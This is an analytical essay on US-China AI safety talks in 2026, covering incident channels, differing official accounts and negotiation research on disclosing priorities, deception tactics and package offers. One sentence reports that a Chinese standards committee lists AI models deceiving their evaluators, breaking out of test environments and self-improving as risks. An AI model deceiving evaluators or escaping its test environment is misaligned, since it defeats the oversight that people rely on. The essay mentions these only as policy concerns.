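According to Sullivan, the second Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the dialogue. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026 after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model capable of breaking into a wide range of computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the model had alarmed both governments. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. A Chinese official who still thought Washington did not want such talks would have been wrong, though this had been true a few months earlier. Beliefs about a counterpart can go out of date quickly when technology changes what the counterpart wants.

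Former US officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason for Washington to want the talks and for Beijing to be careful about what it reveals.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides prepared the next one within their economic and trade talks. Thorbecke had argued for keeping AI safety separate from tariffs and chips so that neither side could use a shared danger as leverage. Combining the subjects creates more opportunities to trade concessions across issues, but it also gives China more reason to suspect that a safety proposal is meant to gain an economic advantage.

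Bessent said before Xi's visit to Washington that the US and China had discussed notifying each other of major AI incidents. According to NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is*, China's response was unclear because Chinese state media had acknowledged only that the two sides discussed AI. Both governments announced an incident channel within days, so anyone who had taken China's earlier silence on notification for a refusal was mistaken.

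The two governments' accounts of 2026 agree on the main points and differ on several others.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September summit in Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel. The leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI" | A dialogue and an incident channel, both for "AI". Nothing about a new name |
| Plans for the next dialogue | Exchange methods of testing models before release, and alert each other to serious incidents | Define "major risk", set rules for reporting incidents, and give more countries a voice |
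| November summit in Shenzhen | Humans must always be involved in military decisions that AI makes | AI must remain under human control |

The disagreement over the name is trivial, but the facts are unusually easy to check. The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the summit from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, did not mention it. China's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Respecting a counterpart's term is different from agreeing to use it. Trump may have mistaken a polite response for consent, or the White House may have known that China had not agreed and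 claimed a small victory anyway. A similar misunderstanding over the word "incident" would matter much more, because one government might expect alerts that the other did not think it had promised.

The Chinese plans in the table come from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The post, which Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators. It called for rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly and in what detail, and on the consequences for failing to report. The American plans come from a speech by Bessent, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

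Incident reporting appears on both lists. Testing before release appears only on the American list, and a voice for other countries appears only on the Chinese one. If each government cares more about its own item than about resisting the other's, they could trade. But each government may have listed only what it wanted the public to hear.

### What Trump said about China's position

On 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Xi was more measured during the visit, saying the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. By 19 November, Trump was saying he and Xi both wanted regulations. The next day he announced they would set up "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting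 with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

Trump thus said both times that China shared his position, although his position had changed in between. Xi's public wording hardly changed. He had called for human control of AI in July, and Xinhua reported the same message from Shenzhen, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) shows. Trump's remarks look like the false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that others think as we do, which Bottom and Paese linked to the fixed-pie belief. But these are only one man's remarks. China may have told him different things in private, and a president benefits at home from saying that a rival agrees with him.

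Trump's remarks about his own country's position were also hard to interpret. On 26 September, as news of the incident channel came out, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also said he would rather not cooperate with China on AI because "we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The headline of Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) contrasted the talks with his public rejection of guardrails.

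A bargaining pose would produce this kind of gap between public refusal and private agreement. But Trump was responding to American lawmakers and executives who wanted to slow AI down, so he may not have been bargaining with China. He could also oppose limits on development and support a hotline without contradicting himself. Either way, a Chinese analyst who relied on the speeches would have underestimated what Washington was willing to sign.

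### What the Shenzhen understanding left open

Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a television interview. The governments did not include it in any written statement after the summit, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Washington had also not explained how much human involvement would be enough, for example whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

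The two governments may therefore have different agreements in mind. They may not have noticed, or they may have preferred a vague understanding to none. Negotiators often leave a difficult point vague on purpose, so the loose wording alone does not show that either government misunderstood the other.

In the same week, the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry called the rules an attempt to suppress the country's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The same day, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was not seeking China's "strangulation" and that he thought the Chinese understood this. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) quotes him as adding that Washington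 insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region.

The ministry's complaint is weak evidence that Colby was wrong about what the Chinese think. He talks to Chinese counterparts directly and may have heard something different from them. The complaint was also about holding back one industry, which is a lesser charge than strangling a country. And the ministry had reason to complain in public whatever its officials believed, because complaints might help get the rules relaxed. The dispute over chips could continue even if neither side were mistaken, because the United States wants to limit China's access to computing power and China wants more of it.

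UDN reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, but neither government appears to have published any results by 5 December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

### Different meanings of safety

Chatham House's 2024 account of how China defined AI risks stressed sovereignty and social stability. A delegation that still relied on it in late 2026 would be partly out of date. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that Chinese concern had shifted from what AI systems say to what they can do. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety grew by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

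Zhao told The Indian Express that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, now lists models deceiving their evaluators, breaking out of test environments and improving themselves as risks. In Switzerland, Chinese officials had reportedly dismissed much the same dangers as academic. If those officials were sincere, the Americans who left thinking that China did not care about loss of control were right at the time, but would be wrong to think so now.

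How much China cares is less clear. TC260's framework is guidance, so developers have no legal duty to follow it. Concordia also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release in the previous year. Chinese officials could take these risks more seriously than they did in 2024 and still rank them well below economic growth.

The second Trump administration, by contrast, avoided the word "safety", according to Siddiqui and colleagues, who cite Vice President JD Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing" about it. Yet Bessent went into the November talks wanting to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, which most specialists would call safety work. A Chinese delegation that judged American interest by how often officials said "safety" would have missed that interest.

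Shared vocabulary can cause the opposite mistake, which is to overestimate agreement. Both governments endorse human control of AI, but Xi was talking about AI in general, while Bessent, speaking after Shenzhen, was talking about military decisions. When Xi called for human control in July, he also warned against "overstretching the national security concept", apparently referring to American trade restrictions. A negotiator who heard only the call for human control might expect China to support any measure that Washington justified on those grounds.

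The fixed-pie belief makes people see conflict where interests are compatible. Vague common terms can cause the opposite mistake, because people may assume they agree and not find out otherwise until they have to write a definition. Yuyuan Tantian raised this problem about the incident channel, writing that if the two sides could not agree on what a "major risk" was, they would be unable to coordinate on anything further.

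### Comparing the two countries' documents

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground between the two countries in documents written for domestic use. In April 2024, they collected 44 documents from governments and companies, mostly published in 2023 or later. These included laws, official standards, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and labelled each relevant passage by the risk or governance method it discussed. Two authors then independently rated how far the countries agreed on each topic. They rated overlap "strong" if the countries agreed consistently, "moderate" if they agreed partly but with notable differences, and "weak" if they differed fundamentally in understanding or emphasis.

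The study found at least moderate overlap between Chinese and American documents on every major category of risk except privacy, where the overlap was weak. Both countries were concerned about the transparency and reliability of AI systems. They also agreed on the importance of consulting many kinds of stakeholder and on using AI to improve safety. These documents give negotiators good reason not to assume that the two countries disagree about everything.

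The method has some weaknesses. The coders settled differences between their ratings by discussion and did not calculate how often they agreed, so it is hard to know whether another team would reach the same results. The sample contained about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, although the number of passages was fairly balanced. One of the richest American sources was Biden's executive order on AI, which the US government has since rescinded.

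Even a perfect comparison of this kind would reveal little about priorities. In the invented example, State A and Coalition C both want full incident alerts and would presumably say so in their policy papers. But the papers would not show that testing is worth 50 points to A and only 10 to C, because governments rarely write down what they would give up to get something else. Counting how often a document mentions a risk would not help much either, since longer documents tend to mention every risk more often.

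The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its domestic audience. This was sensible, since governments often sign declarations partly for appearances. But a domestic rule shows what a government will impose on its own companies, while a safety agreement may require it to reveal something to a rival. Both countries want developers to tell users more about their systems, but that doesn't establish that either would show its test results to the other.

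### What governments and others told the UN

The written submissions that the UN gathered in the six months before its July 2026 Global Dialogue are more direct evidence of priorities. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly, according to Tanner and colleagues.

Agreement can be easier when parties rank the issues differently. Leaving State B aside, suppose a draft in the invented example sets both testing and technical support at 0. If Coalition C accepts full testing, it loses 10 points and State A gains 50. If A accepts full support, it loses 10 and C gains 50. With both concessions, each gains 40 points overall because the issue it cares most about matters little to the other.

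Suppose instead that C ranked the issues as A does, with 50 points for shallow testing and 10 for support. The same exchange would leave A 40 points ahead and C 40 points behind, so C would refuse. A delegation that knew only that C opposed testing could not tell these two cases apart.

The UN results leave less room for such trades than they seem to, because only governments negotiate UN agreements and the results group them together. The speeches at the Dialogue suggest that governments differ. The American speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth, while the EU speaker called for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. If most of the governments that answered have no frontier developers in their countries, the combined ranking could hide quite different views among the few that do.

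A ranking also leaves out how large the differences are. A government that puts capacity-building just ahead of safety would give up little safety to get it. The submissions were also part of a political process, and countries that hope to receive computing power and training have a strong incentive to rank them first, even if they privately worry as much about safety. The consultation is therefore better evidence of what governments want others to provide than of what they would accept in return.

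What governments would accept also depends on their alternatives. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Another 24 signatories have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. A government that can get technical support from one of these groups loses less if the UN talks achieve nothing, so its reservation value in those talks is higher. Other delegations could easily underestimate that value if they looked only at how poor the country was.

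### Measuring the beliefs themselves

The participants' recollections, official statements and policy documents do not directly measure what negotiators thought the other side wanted. Researchers could measure this by adapting the laboratory method and asking officials from each country, in confidence, to rank the issues for themselves and then guess how the other country's officials had ranked them. If American officials correctly guessed that Chinese officials ranked access to chips first, the dispute over chips would look like a real conflict. If each side guessed that the other cared little about loss of control, but both cared a great deal, both would be making a mistake worth correcting.

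A public survey could use the same pair of questions to test whether voters misjudge what people in a rival country want. Such mistakes may limit what the voters' negotiators can sign. The survey would not measure what the negotiators believe, and serving officials would be harder to recruit. They might also disguise their government's priorities, even from a researcher who promised confidentiality.

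## Exchanging priorities before formal talks begin

During pre-negotiation (the contacts and preparation before formal bargaining over terms), delegations can ask their counterparts what they care about instead of guessing, or volunteer their own priorities. Statements made at this stage are not binding, but a counterpart can use them later, so each delegation has to decide how much to disclose.

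### What a delegation can disclose

| What a party discloses | What others can do with it | How they could use it against the party |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome it prefers on each issue, and its ranking of the issues | Propose trades | Ask a high price on the issue it ranks first |
| The reasons behind its positions | Find options that nobody had listed | Press on any weakness the reasons reveal |
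| Its exact points | Calculate what each trade is worth to it | Calculate how much it would pay on each issue |
| Its reservation value | See whether any deal is possible | Offer it that much and no more |

In the invented example, the first row is enough to find the agreement worth 70 points to each party. Suppose the three parties tell each other only this:

| | Ranked first | Ranked joint second | Ranked last |
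|---|---|---|---|
| State A | more testing | less confidentiality, more alerts | less support |
| State B | more confidentiality | less testing, more alerts | less support |
| Coalition C | more support | less confidentiality, more alerts | less testing |

Everyone wants more alerts, so the parties can set that issue at 1. Each of the other three issues is the top priority of exactly one party, so they can settle it the way that party wants. This puts all four issues at 1. Each party can then work out its score, compare it with its reservation value and accept, without telling anyone either figure.

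Rankings do not guarantee that such a draft is the best available, because a trade across issues helps the two parties that make it but can hurt a third. Suppose A, B and C had the same rankings as before but cared almost equally about every issue, giving 28 points to the first, 26 to each joint second and 20 to the last. Each party would get 54 points if all four issues were set at 1, but 72 with full alerts and everything else at 0. To distinguish this case from the earlier one, the parties would also have to say roughly how much more they cared about their first issue than the rest.

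Explaining the reasons behind priorities can reveal deals that ranking them would not. In a common business-school exercise, an oil company wants to buy a petrol station, but the most its buyer may pay is below the owner's minimum. The owner will need a job later and the company needs managers, so a lower price plus a job suits both. Program on Negotiation's *Appealing to Sympathy When Dealing with Difficult Situations* describes an experiment with this exercise by Aiwa Shirako, Gavin Kilduff and Laura Kray. Some owners told the buyer that their spouse was suffering from the long hours at the station, and they were much more likely to reach a deal that met both sides' needs. The owners chose whether to mention this, so those who did may have been more open in general.

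In the AI example, State B ranks confidentiality first because test results would reveal its developers' trade secrets. If State A knew this reason, it could propose that evaluators report what a model can do but not how its developer built it. A might not think of this if it knew only B's ranking.

### Telling and asking

Thompson and Hastie found that negotiators who learned early about the other side earned more, but a talkative counterpart could have caused both the early learning and the higher earnings. Thompson (1991), in *Information exchange in negotiation*, addressed this problem by telling participants how to communicate. In one experiment, both negotiators shared information about their interests. In another, one member of each pair was told either to provide or to seek this information, and the other had no instructions about communicating.

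Providing information and seeking it both made negotiators' judgements of the other side more accurate and led to agreements with more joint gain. It was enough for one member of the pair to do either. Those who provided information did no worse than their opponents. A delegation that wants to exchange priorities may therefore not have to wait for everyone else to agree.

Weingart, Thompson and colleagues (1990) likewise found that sharing information seemed to make agreements more efficient, while how much a party shared did not affect its portion of the total. But in the two experiments in *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* (Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues, 1999), people who revealed their preferences did worse as a result. Experienced negotiators also did much better than novices, especially when the two sides' interests were opposed and the incentives were large.

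Differences in the negotiation task could explain much of this disagreement. Both sides can use information about priorities to find trades where trades exist, but otherwise it mainly helps a counterpart decide where to apply pressure. AI talks probably include both kinds of issue, and the delegations are experienced and have a great deal at stake, so they should not rely on Thompson's finding that candour does not put negotiators at a disadvantage.

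Rivals may also learn less from an exchange than partners do. *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation* (1997) reports that cooperatively motivated pairs reached agreement by exchanging information, while individualistic pairs shared little. Exchanging more information was associated with more accurate perceptions only in the cooperative pairs.

An exchange can also follow one round of talks and prepare for the next. In Thompson and DeHarpport's experiment, negotiators who received a full account of their opponent's interests in one task made better judgements and agreements in later ones. Governments could do something similar between the UN Dialogue's 2026 session and the one due in May 2027. But the experimenters knew the opponent's true interests and had no reason to misreport them. A government may have reason to misreport its own, so its account is less reliable.

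### Imagining what the other side thinks

When a counterpart will not answer questions, negotiators can try to imagine its point of view. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) tested whether this helps. In one study, 76 pairs of MBA students negotiated over the petrol station. The researchers told some buyers to focus on their own role, some to imagine the owner's feelings, and some to imagine the owner's thoughts and interests. In another study, 146 students negotiated eight issues in a job offer, and the recruiters received similar instructions. Each pair could earn at most 13,200 points together in the job negotiation.

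| Instruction | Petrol station: pairs that reached a deal | Job offer: average joint gain | Job offer: pairs that reached the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on own role | 39% | 10,961 | 12% |
| Imagine the other's feelings | 54% | 11,711 | 22% |
| Imagine the other's thoughts | 76% | 12,150 | 40% |

These are large effects for a few sentences of instruction. Recruiters who imagined the candidate's thoughts closed more than half of the gap between the control group's average joint gain and the maximum, a difference of roughly 0.85 standard deviations. They also earned more themselves than recruiters in the control group. Recruiters who imagined the candidate's feelings earned the least of the three groups, and most of the extra joint gain went to the candidates. The advantage of imagining thoughts over imagining feelings was not statistically significant for either the number of deals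 or joint gain.

The students may have reached better agreements without understanding their counterparts better. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments that measured understanding directly, with tasks such as reading facial expressions and predicting a partner's preferences. Before the experiments, 68% of survey respondents expected people to do better on such tasks if told to take the other person's perspective. In the experiments, this instruction did not consistently improve performance and, if anything, slightly reduced it.

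Their last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The control group used whatever strategy they liked.

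| Preparation | Exact predictions out of 20 | Average error in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice of strategy | 4.90 | 1.46 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 3.95 | 1.71 |
| Asking about half the statements | 6.35 and 7.43 (two groups) | 1.21 and 1.15 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.60 | 0.88 |

Asking about every statement raised the number of exact predictions by 1.5 standard deviations. Imagining the other person's view significantly increased the average error. People who asked about half the statements improved only on those they had discussed, as expected, since the statements were chosen to be unrelated. A delegation that asks only about testing may likewise learn nothing about confidentiality.

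On average, participants thought they had made 13.7 exact predictions but had actually made 6.2, and those who had asked questions were not significantly more confident than the rest. If negotiators also misjudge their own accuracy, a delegation's confidence in its briefing is not a good reason to skip asking the other parties about their priorities.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Galinsky and colleagues' students could question their counterpart, and a buyer who had been thinking about the owner's interests may have asked better questions. Eyal and colleagues also suggest that imagining another's perspective could improve negotiations in ways other than through insight, such as by making people more willing to cooperate. They add that it can make people more accurate when they wrongly assume that others resemble them, but less accurate when the resemblance is real. State A might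 therefore correct its mistaken belief that B cares most about testing, but also abandon its correct belief that B wants alerts.

Asking has its own limits. Couples have little reason to mislead each other about their opinions, while negotiators often do.

### Information that gets in the way

Delegations also prepare by collecting facts about the people they will meet, and some of these facts can harm the negotiation. In one experiment, negotiators who already knew something about their counterpart were less likely to exchange information about preferences, whether or not what they knew was relevant to the task. Only those with irrelevant information reached worse agreements as a result. In a second, electronic experiment, negotiators with irrelevant information were more likely to stop looking for a better deal too soon and declare an impasse. They were also less able to use relevant information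 to make trades.

Negotiators who know about a counterpart's career or hobbies may feel they understand that person and so ask fewer questions. This suggests that a briefing should start with what the delegation does not know about its counterpart's priorities, and that biographical details should not replace questions about those priorities. Such details may still help diplomats in ways the experiments did not test, such as building a relationship over several years.

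### Pretending to oppose a shared interest

A party that learns what its counterpart wants can use the information dishonestly. Suppose A tells B that it wants full alerts. B wants them too but claims to be firmly opposed. After some argument, B offers to "concede" full alerts if A accepts weaker testing, with confidentiality and support staying at 1.

| | Testing | State A | State B | Coalition C | Result |
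|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is honest | 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 | Agreement |
| B lies and asks for a little | 0.7 | 55 | 76 | 73 | A can just accept |
| B lies and asks for more | 0.5 | 45 | 80 | 75 | A refuses |

With testing at 0.7, the offer looks generous to A. A believes that B is giving up 20 points on alerts and getting back only 6 on testing, while A itself gains 20 on alerts and loses 15 on testing. In fact, B has given up nothing and has held A to its reservation value of 55. Joint gain falls from 210 to 204.

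At 0.5, B has asked for too much. A would get only 45 points, so it refuses, and B gets its reservation value of 62 instead of the 70 it could have had by being honest. B gains 6 points if the modest lie works and loses 8 if the talks collapse, so even if it cares nothing for its reputation, it should try the lie only if it thinks the chance of success is better than four in seven. C has more to lose from the lie than B does, because it gains 3 points if the lie works and loses 30 if there is no deal.

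*A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) describes a simulated negotiation in which the two sides wanted the same outcome on one issue. Participants misrepresented that shared interest in 28% of their negotiations. Some claimed to want the opposite, while others kept quiet when the other person offered them what they wanted, as B could if A proposed, unprompted, to pay for alerts. The tactic led to favourable outcomes. People with individualistic motives were more likely to use it, and it was less common when both sides realised that they had a common interest.

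A party can deceive another without knowing exactly how much the other values each item. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) gives the example of a man and a woman dividing three apples and three oranges. Each fruit is worth $5 to him, while she wants only the apples, which are worth $10 each to her. If both are honest, they can each get $20, with two apples for her and the rest for him. If she says that she likes all the fruit equally, he may think it fair to take the oranges and give her the apples. He then gets $15 and she gets $30.

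She has copied his preferences. For someone who already knows the other's ranking, this is the best possible lie under the assumptions in Nazari and Gratch's *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, which include a counterpart who tells the truth and wants an even split. Nazari and Gratch acknowledge that these assumptions are restrictive and might not hold in real settings. The lie is also easy to believe because it matches the fixed-pie belief.

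Gratch and colleagues also tested the lie on 75 people online, who read a conversation about dividing fruit and imagined taking part. Everyone received the same offer. When the opponent had falsely claimed to share their ranking, 88% accepted, compared with 56% when the opponent had asked questions but revealed nothing. When the opponent had been honest, 58% accepted, because they could see that the opponent was keeping most of the benefit. Participants trusted the liar about as much as the honest opponent. However, they were judging a short written exchange with nothing at stake, and a delegation with months to study a counterpart should be harder to fool.

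### Declaring values before negotiating

Lying is less attractive if the rules for the later negotiation make lying risky. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) designed rules of this kind for computer agents. Each agent knows the other's goal and what achieving it alone would cost the other, but not how much the other values it. Before negotiating, both agents declare at the same time how much their own goals are worth to them.

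Suppose two governments, State A and State B, need the same set of safety tests. Either could develop the tests alone for $10 million, or they could develop them together for a total of $12 million. The tests are worth $15 million to State A and $13 million to State B. If both declare values of at least $10 million, the rules treat those values as true and divide the apparent gain equally.

| | A declares | B declares | A pays | B pays |
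|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | $15m | $13m | $7m | $5m |
| Only B understates | $15m | $10m | $8.5m | $3.5m |
| Both understate | $10m | $10m | $6m | $6m |

Each government has reason to understate the tests' worth, but the rules penalise a government that declares too little. If B declares $9 million and A declares at least $10 million, A can make B a take-it-or-leave-it offer or develop the tests alone. A might demand that B pay $9 million. B would do better to declare $10 million, and so would A. Neither would be telling the truth, but the joint project would go ahead, and B would gain nothing by lying, since it would have paid $5 million if both had been honest.

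If both governments declare less than $10 million, the strict mechanism ends the negotiation without a deal. If they have adopted the tolerant mechanism instead, they continue negotiating and divide whatever gain appears to remain.

This matters when neither government would develop the tests alone. Suppose the tests are worth $8 million to A and $7 million to B. The project is worthwhile because their combined value exceeds the $12 million cost. The strict mechanism prevents it, because neither government would declare more than the tests are worth to it. The tolerant mechanism allows it, and if both are honest, A pays $6.5 million and B pays $5.5 million. But if B expects A to declare $8 million, it can declare $4 million and pay only that. If A likewise expects B to declare $7 million and so declares $5 million, the declarations total $9 million and the project fails.

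Zlotkin and Rosenschein conclude that the strict mechanism is more stable and the tolerant one more efficient. Stability here means that agents have less reason to depart from the recommended strategy. Neither mechanism makes honesty the best strategy. Both work well when each party would carry out the project alone, because everybody then knows that cooperation saves money. They work poorly when it is uncertain whether the project is worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that some mutually beneficial deals must fail under the same uncertainty.

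Governments would find these rules hard to adopt. They would need to know what each could do alone, and they would have to apply the rule when a party had declared too low a value. The mechanisms also cover only two parties and one joint project. But an agreed consequence for declaring a low value could be useful in cost-sharing. For example, a country that said it placed little value on a shared test might have to accept the others' terms if it later wanted access.

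### Safeguards for an honest party

Disclosing in steps limits what an honest delegation can lose. State A could reveal which outcome it prefers on each issue, wait for the others to do the same, and only then share its ranking of the issues. If a counterpart gave nothing in return, A could stop. *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining with communication* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003) links this kind of exchange to the finding that people who can talk to each other bargain better than economic theory predicts.

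When parties take turns stating their preferences, the second can copy the first, as the woman with the apples did. Delegations can avoid this by writing down their preferences and exchanging them at the same time. If B falsely wrote that it wanted no alerts, A and C might have written the same, and B could lose the 20 points that full alerts are worth to it. This protection is weak if A has already called for alerts in public, because B then knows that its lie doesn't carry that risk.

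Delegations should also rank their priorities for each other before they exchange point values. B can hold A to exactly 55 points only if it knows how many points A gives to testing and alerts and the lowest total A would accept. If B knows only that A ranks testing first, it cannot tell whether A would accept 0.7 or refuse anything below 0.9. A wrong guess would end the talks, so B has more reason to be honest. Delegations can still lie about their rankings, but it is harder for them to judge how much they could gain by lying.

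A delegation can check a counterpart's claims against its record. If B claims to oppose alerts, A can look at B's domestic reporting rules, its comments on earlier drafts and what it has told C. Inconsistencies between a party's statements and its offers can also be a sign of deception, according to Gratch and colleagues. But a government may have honest reasons for an apparent inconsistency. For example, it may want its own companies to report incidents to it without wanting to tell a rival about them.

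A can test the claim more directly by asking whether B would like to drop alerts. A country that really opposed them should welcome this. But B would actually get only 50 points without alerts if the other three issues stayed at 1, so it would have to refuse or explain why it had changed its mind. A should ask this before formal talks, when the question doesn't commit it to anything, because A would also get only 50 points if B said yes.

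Past conduct is a poor guide when preferences have changed. The second Trump administration, for example, at first showed little interest in AI talks with China but changed its mind in spring 2026. A delegation that finds a mismatch between another party's stated priorities and its past conduct should therefore ask what has changed before accusing it of bad faith.

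## Using package offers to learn what others value

Delegations that tell each other their priorities still have to decide whether to believe each other. A package offer, which settles several issues at once and which the other side must accept or refuse as a whole, can give them better evidence. A delegation can make two or more such offers that it values equally and let its counterpart choose. The delegation loses nothing by doing this, and the choice shows what its counterpart cares about.

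### Two offers of equal value to State A

Suppose State A in the invented example is willing to set support and alerts at 1 but doesn't know how State B weighs testing against confidentiality, so A offers B two packages.

| | Testing | Confidentiality | State A | State B | Coalition C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First package | 1 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Second package | 0.6 | 0 | 70 | 28 | 94 |

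B takes the first package. Its extra testing is worth 20 points to A and its extra confidentiality loses A 20, so the two cancel out for A. If B were A's mirror image on these two issues, as the fixed-pie belief assumes, B would have been indifferent between the packages. A can therefore conclude that B cares more about confidentiality, relative to testing, than A does, and that both can gain by trading.

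The choice does not prove that confidentiality is B's top priority, because a country that gave testing 40 points and confidentiality 20 would also prefer the first package, by 20 points to 16 on those two issues. To find out which matters more to B, A could add a third package with both issues at 0.8, which B would choose over the first only if it cared more about testing. But that package is worth only 64 points to A, so A could lose 6 points by offering it.

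B could choose the second package to mislead A, but it would then get only 28 points, far less than the 62 it gets without a deal. A choice between real offers is therefore more believable than a statement. B's answer is less believable if it refuses both packages and only says which is closer to what it needs. For example, A might start with two packages that are each worth 75 points to A, one worth 57.5 to B and the other 26. B would refuse both. If it said that the first was closer, A could test this by offering more confidentiality next. Negotiators make several offers of equal value to themselves without being told to. *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) describes how the psychologists Dean Pruitt and Steven Lewis watched people in 1975 try several offers at one level of profit before they conceded and tried a lower one.

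The method also reveals information about A. If B guesses that A values the packages equally, B can work out that A would give up full access to test results for 0.4 of testing, but B does not learn A's reservation value. A also has to know its own priorities well enough to build packages it values equally, which may be hard for a delegation whose ministries disagree.

### Why packages can succeed where separate bargaining fails

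Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that private information generally prevents some worthwhile trades of a single object. *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025) shows that a deal with several parts can avoid this problem. If both sides know the largest total gain they could achieve and can make offers on packages of issues, they can reach an efficient agreement even though neither knows which combination would produce that gain. If they bargain over every issue separately, they always lose some of the gain.

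Slides for Sonnenschein's lecture *Negotiation as the Art of the Deal* (2018) give an example in which a seller has four goods. The first two are worth nothing to him and the other two are worth 40 each. The buyer values one good in each pair at 50 and the other at 10, but the seller doesn't know which is which. Both know that the best trade would produce a gain of 70. That trade consists of the first two goods and whichever of the last two the buyer values at 50.

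The seller offers the first three goods for 75, or the first two and the fourth for 75. He gains 35 from either sale, because each includes one good he values at 40. The buyer gains 35 from the right package and loses 5 on the wrong one, so she picks the right one. The seller learns which good she wants without asking, and they split the whole gain equally.

This would not work if each item were priced separately. *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016), which presents an earlier version of the theory, gives an example. Alice has two rugs that are worth nothing to her. Bob values one at 10 and the other at 2, but Alice doesn't know which he prefers. If she sells him both together for 6, each of them gains 6. If she asks 3 for each rug, Bob buys only the one he values at 10. To sell both immediately at separate prices, she could charge no more than 2 for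 each. She does better to ask more, sell one rug now and try to sell the other later, but the delay wastes part of the gain.

Their theorem covers two parties who take turns making offers and lose something with each round of delay. If both know the total gain available and can demand a share of it, every stable pattern of play leads to an immediate agreement that achieves the whole gain. A pattern that wasted some of the gain would not be stable, because one side could propose a deal that both knew to be better. The parties also divide the gain as they would if neither had private information. If each round of delay costs both of them 10% of what remains, the party that offers first gets about 53% and the other about 47%.

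The offers can be simple. Pricing every combination of 20 rugs would take more than a million prices, but Alice could instead announce what each rug is worth to her and how much she wants to gain overall, then let Bob choose the rugs. The procedure also doesn't have to be designed around the parties' beliefs, so it avoids Hellwig's objection to the compensation schemes for large groups.

### How far AI talks meet the conditions

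The theorem covers only two parties, so it fits talks between the United States and China better than talks at the UN or in a standards committee. With a third party, one counterpart's choice no longer determines which package is adopted. In the example, C would choose the second package, which gives it 94 points instead of 70. A would learn something about both counterparts, but it could not give each the package it chose. C's choice would also be a poor guide to its priorities, because C prefers less testing and less confidentiality and the second package has less of both.

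The parties must also know the total gain, and this condition is the hardest to meet in AI talks because governments can't be sure that there is a gain at all. Jackson and Sonnenschein's main reason for thinking that negotiators might know the total is that differences between issues average out when there are many issues. In one of their examples, a rug produces a gain of 0, 2, 2 or 10 with equal odds. If the gains on different rugs are independent, four rugs produce 14 on average, with a standard deviation of 55% of that figure. With a hundred rugs, the standard deviation falls to 11% of the average. The current talks have about four main issues, and their values are probably correlated, since a government that distrusts its rival will expect less from all of them.

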